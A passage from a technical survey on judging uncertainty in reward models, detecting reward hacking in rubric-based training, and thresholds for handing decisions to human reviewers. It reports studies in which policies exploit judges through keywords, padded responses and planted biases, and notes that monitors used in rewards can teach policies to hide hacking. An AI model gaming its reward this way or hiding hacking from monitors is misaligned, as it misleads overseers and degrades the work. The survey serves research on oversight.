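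| Signal | Llama 70B, JudgeBench | Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | Llama 70B, RewardBench | Qwen 32B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.145 | 0.107 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.224 | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Probe | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.106 |

On JudgeBench, repeated sampling took far more computation than asking for a percentage and gave worse calibration for both models. The probe was the best calibrated there, but its confidence estimates were too low on RewardBench, where the judges were right more often. Radharapu and colleagues explain that high accuracy on an easy test makes an overconfident judge look well calibrated. A loop's designer should therefore check calibration on difficult comparisons, such as those between the best policies in a late round. The probe still needs trusted labels that mark a set of verdicts as right or wrong.

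### Disagreement among reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early and influential paper on learning rewards from human choices, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same job. They used disagreement among the models to choose which pairs of clips to show people.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained three reward models that differed in their random starting points and the order of their training data. They measured disagreement as the largest gap between any two scores for the same response:

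$$u(x,y)=\max_{i,j}\big(r^{(i)}(x,y)-r^{(j)}(x,y)\big)$$

When three models score the same response, their disagreement is the highest score minus the lowest, so scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give a disagreement of 0.7. Discarding cases with high disagreement made the remaining scores more accurate. The method takes roughly three times as much compute for training and scoring as a single model, and it misses any error that all three models learned from their shared data.

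The gap between reward models' scores can also be misleading when the models learn only from comparisons. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 2, and another scores them 6 and 7. The models' scores for each response differ by 5, but both models prefer the second response by the same margin. Lou and colleagues trained on numerical ratings, which fix the scale. A loop that learns from comparisons should instead measure how much the models disagree about the difference between the two responses' scores.

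### Distance from the training data

A reward model is more likely to be wrong about behaviour unlike anything it learned from. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, measure this with

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here *φ* is a list of numbers, computed from the reward model's internal state, that describes a pair of responses. The matrix Σ is small in directions that the training data covered well, and *λ* sets the scale. The score is close to 1 for a familiar pair and higher for an unfamiliar one. The method needs only one reward model and one pass per pair, so it takes less compute than an ensemble.

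An uncertainty score can miss errors on familiar cases. If the training labels favoured long answers, for example, the reward model will prefer another long answer and give it a low uncertainty score. The score may also be high for cases that are easy to judge. A robot falling over in an unfamiliar way is an obvious failure, but a reward model trained on other falls might give it a high uncertainty score.

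### Ignorance and ambiguity

A reward model may be unsure because it has seen too few examples (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels would help with an unfamiliar gait. But if half of users want the Ant to lie right side up and half want it upside down, more labels will only confirm the split. Both cases can produce a margin of zero, so the margin alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

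Lou and colleagues try to measure ambiguity and ignorance separately. Each of their reward models predicts an average rating and how much ratings will vary. They use the predicted variation to represent ambiguity and disagreement between the models to represent ignorance. They acknowledge that the two are usually hard to distinguish in practice.

The difference affects whom the loop should ask. Xu and colleagues send cases to a stronger judge based on distance alone, since even a very capable judge may not help when people's preferences differ. In a reward loop, an ambiguous case should go to the person who set the task.

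Some apparent judge errors may reflect ambiguous cases. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 72 of Jev's most confident errors on test sets where several people had rated each case. The raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested their distance signal with a small reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. When a pair's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judged it instead. For comparison, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which style can mislead the reward model.

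| Test and share of pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench, all | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench, all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Having DeepSeek-R1 judge uncertain pairs instead of the same number of random pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.5 points on RewardBench and 4.8 on RM-Bench. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge, but on RewardBench, judging 274 of them in 245 seconds brought accuracy to 89.2%, about the same as judging 1,270 random pairs in 541 seconds.

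The benefit shrank when Xu and colleagues used these verdicts to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model won 29.8% of comparisons when about 18% of pairs were sent based on uncertainty, 28.5% when a similar number were sent at random, and 28.1% when none were sent. On MT-Bench, another test, random selection did slightly better at the lowest number of calls.

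The fallback here was a model, DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators but did not test this. The results might not carry over to humans, because the largest gains on RM-Bench came in mathematics and code, where DeepSeek-R1 was far more accurate than the reward model. A human reviewer might be slow at such questions but much better at judging whether a robot moves naturally. The fallback needs to be right in the cases where the first judge is wrong.

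### Finding likely labelling errors for people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, that directs its questions to people. The system first has GPT-4o label which response in each pair is better, then trains a reward model on those labels.

For each pair, the system subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one, then sorts the pairs by the difference. A large positive difference means the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label. A difference that is near zero or negative means the label doesn't fit the pattern the reward model learned from the rest of the data, so the label is more likely to be wrong.

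The sorted differences form a curve with two bends, which the system uses as rough boundaries. It keeps the labels at the top, where agreement is strongest, and reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone. People label pairs from the next part of the curve. The system then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeats the process for up to five rounds.

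The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. With people labelling 6% of the data, agreement with human preferences on HH-RLHF rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, where people labelled 7%, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the resulting reward models to label the full datasets and trained new reward models on those labels, which raised agreement to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

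They also trained language models on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained models'.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

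RLTHF even beat full human labelling, possibly because it also removed noisy human labels. But its advantage over random selection comes partly from how it weights and filters labels. In another test, the researchers kept the selection but no longer counted each human label four times or excluded doubtful AI labels. After five rounds on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full system. A reward loop could likewise ask good questions and gain little if thousands of wrong automatic verdicts outweigh the answers.

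The method also assumes that most of the AI labels are right. If GPT-4o made the same mistake throughout, the reward model would learn the mistake and give those labels high scores. RLTHF guards against this by asking people about under 0.1% of the data, sampled from the part of the curve where the reward model agrees most with the labels.

Rubric training produces enough verdicts to plot such a curve, but a robot loop that compares eight policies per round probably doesn't, unless it compares many individual rollouts.

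### When selection beats random choice

Other studies of preference learning give mixed results. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes a system that learns how a person trades off competing goals. Replacing its chosen questions with random ones made learning significantly slower and often less consistent. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that simply choosing the most uncertain pairs worked poorly at first and caught up later, possibly because a model trained on few labels also estimates its own uncertainty poorly. So a new loop might do better with varied or random questions in its early rounds.

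The main negative result still comes from Oh and colleagues. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, their selection method even did worse than random choice for one of their models. But the method favoured pairs with a large predicted difference, so the study does not test asking about close calls.

The results may conflict because only some of the methods replaced doubtful verdicts. In the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and in RLTHF, each answer replaced a verdict that was likely to be wrong. Oh and colleagues' method chose which examples to learn from, and the same AI judge labelled them however they were chosen. A trigger in a reward loop replaces a doubtful verdict with a person's, so the positive results are probably more relevant.

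### When judges share the same mistakes

The main objection to all these signals is that models tend to make the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

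Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much a group of judges is really worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ̄*, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Their main group was five small models, each used with two prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent showed one set of responses to be significantly better, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not. A loop that compares two policies should therefore count each pair of rollouts as one observation, however many judges vote on it.

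Using judges from different companies did not help much. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time. If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, their majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. The panel of three leading models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference for rubric training may also share errors.

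Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. The mixed group had the best majority verdicts on a set of safety comparisons, but on RewardBench it scored 91.5%, below the three frontier models. Hossain and colleagues also tried voting rules that discount judges with similar errors. None passed the researchers' test for usefulness in any of 11 further settings, which covered factual accuracy and code.

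Shared mistakes are most damaging when the first judge is confident. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 84 of Jev's most confident errors and looked at the verdicts of three inexpensive language model judges on the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, where independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. They also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider.

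This limits what a loop can gain by passing uncertain cases from one model to another. When Rao and Callison-Burch kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of these language models, accuracy never exceeded the best single judge's by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. The arrangement is still a reasonable way to save money, since it often cut costs by more than half. Xu and colleagues saw larger gains over their reward model because DeepSeek-R1 was right in many cases where the reward model was wrong.

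A human reviewer who sees only the same video as the judge may repeat its mistakes. The reviewer will be a more independent check if they also have evidence the judge lacked, such as force readings.

When every judge confidently makes the same error, signals based on doubt or disagreement do not detect it, so the loop also needs to audit some of the cases on which its judges agree. Hossain and colleagues needed about 100 trusted labels to choose between voting rules. A loop could use a similar number of audited cases to measure how accurate its judges are and how often they are wrong on the same cases.

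## Reading signs that the policy is exploiting the reward

A judge's uncertainty is least useful as a signal to ask a human once the policy has learned to exploit the judge. Training favours whatever scores well, including responses that the judge confidently gets wrong. As those responses become more common, the proxy reward rises and the judge may have fewer uncertain verdicts to pass to a person. To detect this, a trigger for human review has to compare the proxy reward with a separate measure.

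### How a rare error becomes common

Training can turn a judge's error that affects very few of the original model's responses into one that affects most of the trained model's. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this process amplification. Keeping the responses with high scores during training is enough to cause it, even if the policy doesn't understand the judge's weakness.

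Suppose 2% of a model's responses contain a phrase that always gets the judge's approval, although those responses are useless. The judge approves 30% of the other responses, all of them correctly. In each round, the model learns to imitate the approved responses. After four rounds, 72% of responses contain the phrase. The approval rate has risen from 31% to 80%, but the share of good responses has fallen from 29% to 9%. Monitoring the judge's confidence won't reveal this if the judge is equally confident every time it sees the phrase.

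Reward models have the same weakness. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model that outputs only a score lets the policy exploit areas where the model is overconfident and wrong.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which a loop for improving AI agents found, with no hint from earlier attempts, that its judge was sensitive to certain keywords. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the agent copied the right wording, and the rise looked just like a real improvement on the scoreboard. The researchers also spent six rounds refining another judge's prompt against 54 expert-labelled code repositories, and this failed too.

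In another defence, the judge writes its own answer before seeing the policy's. According to *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), this stops the policy from winning approval through presentation. But if the judge's own answer is wrong, the policy learns to reproduce the mistake, and its scores look excellent throughout.

### Comparing the training judge with a stronger one

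In rubric training, a stronger judge can take the place of the success flag that the grid-world alarm relied on.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health questions with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a repeat of the experiment with science rubrics, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

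The gap between the medical scores grew from 29 points to as much as 44, but its size alone would make a poor trigger, because a lenient judge gives higher scores than a strict one even if the policy is not exploiting it. But a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises, so Yang and colleagues treat only that divergence as a sign of reward hacking.

The stronger judge's errors could also change as the policy changes, so the researchers looked at the criteria on which the judges disagreed and at the responses. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Claude did not. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every response reached the length limit. A reviewer would probably need only a few examples to see the problem.

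A loop that detects this divergence can try a repair before asking a human. In *Rubric Dropout*, leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the repair slowed the exploitation without stopping it.

### The exploitation rate

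Mahmoud and colleagues measure exploitation one criterion at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four main runs, pairing a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) with each of two fields, medicine and science. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge and had no influence on training, so any difference in scores came from the judges.

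The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,A_t\cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\,\in\,A_t} w_c}$$

Here *w* is the weight of criterion *c*. The set *A* contains every criterion, across all the test prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint *t* but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. The set *B* contains the criteria that all three panel members reject at checkpoint *t*.

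Suppose the response about chest pain previously earned credit only for avoiding jargon. At the next checkpoint, the judge also credits it with recommending emergency care (weight 1.0) and naming the warning signs (weight 0.7). If the whole panel rejects the credit for warning signs, the exploitation rate is 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%. The jargon criterion doesn't count because its credit isn't new. If even one panel member accepted that credit for warning signs, the rate would be zero, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

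| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Testing the weak judge before training would not have revealed this rise. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

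The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level. The policy writes a new response at every checkpoint, so some credits are new only by chance. The panel can also be wrong, and models from different companies often make the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts, using a score that gives equal weight to passed and failed criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, the same as the panel members. So when the panel rejects a credit from this judge, it is unclear which is right, and some of the 15–28% may not be exploitation.

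The evidence against the weak judge is stronger. It agreed less with the experts, and a separate medical test, scored by GPT-4.1 on physicians' criteria, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on that test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Each setting had only one training run, so the timing could vary between runs.

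The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to explain what went wrong in 53,447 of the individual rejected credits. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. A loop could respond without asking a person, by splitting criteria with several requirements or using a better judge.

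### A signal that needs no panel

Regrading with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses per prompt. They then measure how likely the policy would be to write the same responses with and without the rubric:

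$$\Delta^{(t)}=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\big]$$

Here *o* is a response, and each *ℓ* is its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The first is calculated from the prompt alone and the second from the prompt and the rubric. If the averages are −1.0 and −0.6, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

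Responses written with the rubric in view make a good target because the untrained model already follows explicit criteria well. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model 0.75 when it wrote with the rubric and 0.25 when it wrote without it. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge. A policy that learns to exploit the judge presumably stops getting closer to the responses written with the rubric.

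In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the medical runs with the weak judge, it peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies and 75 steps earlier for the largest. Stopping at that point would have lowered the panel score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest. The gap was therefore the better guide to choosing a checkpoint, but either method would have lost little in these runs.

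A live loop would identify the peak somewhat later than these results suggest, because it can do so only after the gap starts to widen again. The gap also can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, since its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

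### Judging with and without the rubric

To find out whether a higher rubric score meant a better response, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare the trained model's responses with the original's, first using the rubric and then without it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The reversal can't be due to a weak judge, because the same models made both comparisons.

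Without the rubric, the panel rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors and other unwanted content. A longer response can satisfy more criteria, and these rubrics deducted little for false claims. During training, responses grew to almost three times their original length, and the number of incorrect claims rose. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train another model with more penalties in its rubric.

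The conflict was smaller with HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding unwanted content. In 33% of the prompts where both comparisons had a winner, the trained model won under the rubric but the original model won when the judges did not use it. The figure was 70% for the training rubrics.

The judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long response with several errors below a short, accurate one. Their verdicts therefore partly reflect the researchers' view of a good answer. Someone with a complicated medical question might reasonably prefer the longer answer, but no person compared the two models' responses overall.

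For this reason, a disagreement between the two kinds of judging is a good time to ask a human. The loop could add an obvious criterion itself, such as a penalty for false claims, but a person has to decide how much extra length is acceptable in return for more complete advice. A reviewer could decide by comparing a few pairs of responses on which the two kinds of judging disagree, and the new criterion would apply to every later response.

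### Planted biases with a known onset

To test how early a signal appears, researchers need to know when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that makes this possible. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied grid worlds.) They planted a known bias in the reward:

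$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+0.5\,b$$

The first term on the right is an ordinary judge's score. A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the response contains the planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The four planted features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

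The researchers define the onset of exploitation as the first step where the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores reaches a threshold and the planted feature appears in a large enough share of the highest-scoring responses. The bonus is 0.5, so an average gap of 0.10 means that one response in five receives it. The researchers tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. The table gives that step, the range across all twelve pairs, and the onset estimated by a detection agent that could not see the unbiased score.

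| Planted feature and dataset | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm closing, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Fixed format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

These onsets are too far apart for a single scheduled review. A review at step 100 would have found only two of the six exploits, and by step 500 the warm closing had already been established for more than 400 steps. Features that often appeared in good responses early in training tended to have earlier onsets, probably because the policy could collect the bonus without making its answers worse. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the policy took much longer to exploit it.

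The harm also varied with the bias. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Exploiting the warm closing reduced the trained score to 43.2, erasing most of the gain. Self-praise reduced it to 36.1, well below the score before training. An alarm that detects only that exploitation has begun is therefore not enough to estimate how valuable a reviewer's answer would be.

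### An agent that reads the training log

The detection agent, RHDA, is a language model with tools for searching a training log. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores. It compares early responses with late ones, looks for a suspicious pattern and measures how often that pattern appears at different training steps. Then it narrows down when the pattern began and reports that step with supporting examples.

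The table's estimates come from the version based on Qwen3.5-plus, which found exploitation in all six runs for about five cents per run. Four estimates fell within the onset range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps too early. The estimate for the fixed format, which developed gradually, had the largest delay, at 82 steps after the most common onset.

Simpler methods did worse. A monitor that read responses at 16 fixed points missed three of the six exploits. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found all six but was sometimes far off about when they began. With Claude Opus, it placed the start of the fixed format 180 steps too early, and with Claude Haiku, it placed the start of one case of self-praise 302 steps too early.

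RHDA was better at identifying when the exploitation occurred than at identifying its cause. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the policy learned to end responses with phrases such as "feel free". The agent labeled this length inflation, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. A reviewer should therefore see the example responses as well as the agent's label.

People seem able to recognise such habits when they know what to look for. Five of the researchers rated them as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses, without knowing which stage of training the responses came from. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time.

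The main gap in the evidence is the false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues scored the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation, not on the two runs where the policy never exploited the planted bias. Suppose 10 of 100 runs involve exploitation and the agent detects them all. If it also raises an alarm in 5% of the clean runs, about 69% of its alarms will be right. At 30%, only about 27% will be right, and the reviewer will spend most of the time on clean runs. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain, since six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

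The agent also read complete logs after training had finished. It could estimate the onset accurately even if the evidence became clear only much later, so these results don't show how soon it would raise an alarm during a live run. Each run had one planted bias, and a real judge may have several.

### Warnings from inside the model or before training

Monitors that read the policy's internal activations can check each response as the policy writes it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), such monitors flagged nearly all of 278 hacking responses, with few false alarms on 275 ordinary ones. They still did so after the policy was trained with a reward that used them to discourage hacking. But the test responses were the same before and after training, so the result doesn't show whether the monitors would catch a new kind of hacking.

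Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that using an alarm in the reward can teach the policy to hide its hacking from the monitor. A loop that is meant to call a person should therefore keep at least one signal of hacking out of training.

SimHack is a simulator meant to predict hacking before training starts. It learns from a few smaller runs how hacking spreads from one training prompt to others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model, defined as the point when at least half of the responses are hacks. Across eight new training recipes, its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe.

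A loop could use such a forecast to schedule a review shortly before the expected onset. However, the simulator needs software that can already label hacks, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has thought to look for. The researchers had this software because they knew the loopholes in their coding tasks.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests whether the policy can predict what the proxy will accept and identify a way to exploit it. A policy might have this knowledge before it starts to hack, so the test could in principle give an earlier warning than the policy's responses do.

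### What the signals offer a reviewer

The table compares the signals by what they cost, when they appear and what they would show a reviewer.

| Signal | Extra cost | When it appears | What it shows the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge against a stronger judge, from Yang and colleagues | One expensive judge at each checkpoint | Once quality starts to fall | Whether gains are real, and which criteria the judge credits too easily |
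| Exploitation rate, from Mahmoud and colleagues | Three leading models at each checkpoint | As wrong credits increase | The individual credits that the panel rejects |
| Self-internalization gap, from Mahmoud and colleagues | Ten extra responses per test prompt, but no judge | Shortly after progress stops | Only that progress has stopped |
| Judging with and without the rubric, from Mahmoud and colleagues | Two sets of comparisons by strong judges | Whenever the loop compares checkpoints | Which qualities the rubric may be missing |
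| Log-reading agent, from Wang and colleagues | About five cents per run | Tested only on complete logs | A likely starting point, with example responses |
| Activation monitor, from *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* | Access to the policy's internals and labelled examples | With each response | Which responses resemble known hacks |
| SimHack, from Deng and colleagues | Several smaller training runs with labelled hacks | Before training | When hacking is likely to take over, and which prompts may spread it |

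A sensible loop would run the low-compute checks continuously and use the compute-heavy judges to confirm an alarm before calling a person. Judging without the rubric should also run on a schedule, because the low-compute checks may not detect that the rubric is missing a criterion. No study has tested this combination.

### From an alarm to a human decision

None of these studies paused a training run, showed a person the evidence, and measured whether the person's decision led to a better policy. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated their stopping points after the runs had ended, and RHDA's reports led to no changes in training.

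*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a signal from inside the reward model as an alarm that automatically stopped training early. The resulting policy did better than both a policy trained without the alarm and one trained with a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model.

SimHack comes closest to informing a human choice. Deng and colleagues designed several orders for the training prompts by hand and used the simulator's predictions to pick four of them. In real training runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with those four than with four standard orders. But the researchers chose the orders before training, not in response to an alarm.

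Detecting reward hacks may not help much if people can't keep up with the repairs. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic report that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. An alarm should therefore include a question that a reviewer can answer quickly. The loop could show a response from before the suspected start of the hacking beside one from after it, point out what changed and ask whether the change is an improvement. If the reviewer says no, the loop could return to the earlier checkpoint and revise the reward from there.

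## Setting the threshold for handing over a decision

Once the loop has a usable signal, it needs a threshold, the level of confidence below which it hands the decision to a person. The right level depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much time and effort a review takes, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

### The basic rule

Suppose a judge picks the better of two policies and is right with probability *p*. If a wrong choice costs *L*, accepting the verdict has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. A reviewer whose time costs *c* and who is wrong with probability *e* brings the expected loss to *c* + *eL*. The loop should therefore defer when

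$$p<1-e-\frac{c}{L}$$

With a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time and a review cost of 5, the threshold is 0.65 if a mistake costs 20, 0.85 if it costs 100 and 0.895 if it costs 1,000. It never rises above 0.90, because a judge that is right more often than the reviewer should keep the decision even when reviews are free. If a mistake costs less than 12.5, the threshold drops below 0.5 and the loop should never ask, because the judge's confidence in the better of two options is always at least 0.5.

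The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who derived the best way to reject doubtful cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the standard form of Chow's rule, a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining to decide carries a fixed penalty, so the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below that fixed penalty. Here the fixed penalty is *e* + *c*/*L*. When both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the rule agrees with the value-of-information calculation.

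When releasing a bad policy loses much more than releasing an acceptable one gains, the loop needs two thresholds. In the earlier release example, an acceptable policy was worth 100, a bad one lost 1,000 and the reviewer was right 90% of the time. If we subtract 5 for each review, the loop should ask when the probability that the policy is acceptable is between about 0.55 and 0.98. It should hold the policy back without asking if the probability is lower, and release it without asking if the probability is higher.

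The judge's confidence only needs to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But if a mistake carries a loss of 100, a judge that reports 0.88 and is right only 78% of the time will keep a decision with an expected loss of 22, when a review would have reduced it to 15.

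*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A rubric loop could similarly set one threshold for "satisfied" verdicts and another for "not satisfied" verdicts. In rubric training, nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were criteria wrongly marked as satisfied, so "satisfied" verdicts would need the stricter threshold.

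### Learning where the reviewer is better

The basic rule uses a single error rate for the reviewer, but a person may be excellent at judging a gait and poor at judging force from a video. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the system also learns which cases the person handles well. Older methods apply a fixed penalty to every case handed over, while learning to defer uses the loss that the person's own answer would cause. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same in every case.

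One example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should still make the decision.

The same thing can happen in a reward loop. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a mistake counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 5, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time on average. The single threshold is therefore 0.85.

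| Question | Judge's confidence | Reviewer's accuracy | Loss if automatic | Loss if reviewed | Single threshold | Case-by-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gait look natural? | 0.70 | 0.98 | 30 | 7 | Review | Review |
| Does the arm press too hard? | 0.75 | 0.74 | 25 | 31 | Review | Automatic |
| Did the robot push with its hands? | 0.88 | 0.98 | 12 | 7 | Automatic | Review |

Both rules use two reviews, but the expected loss for the three cases is 50 with the single threshold and 39 with the case-by-case rule. The single threshold does worse than reviewing everything, which would have an expected loss of 45.

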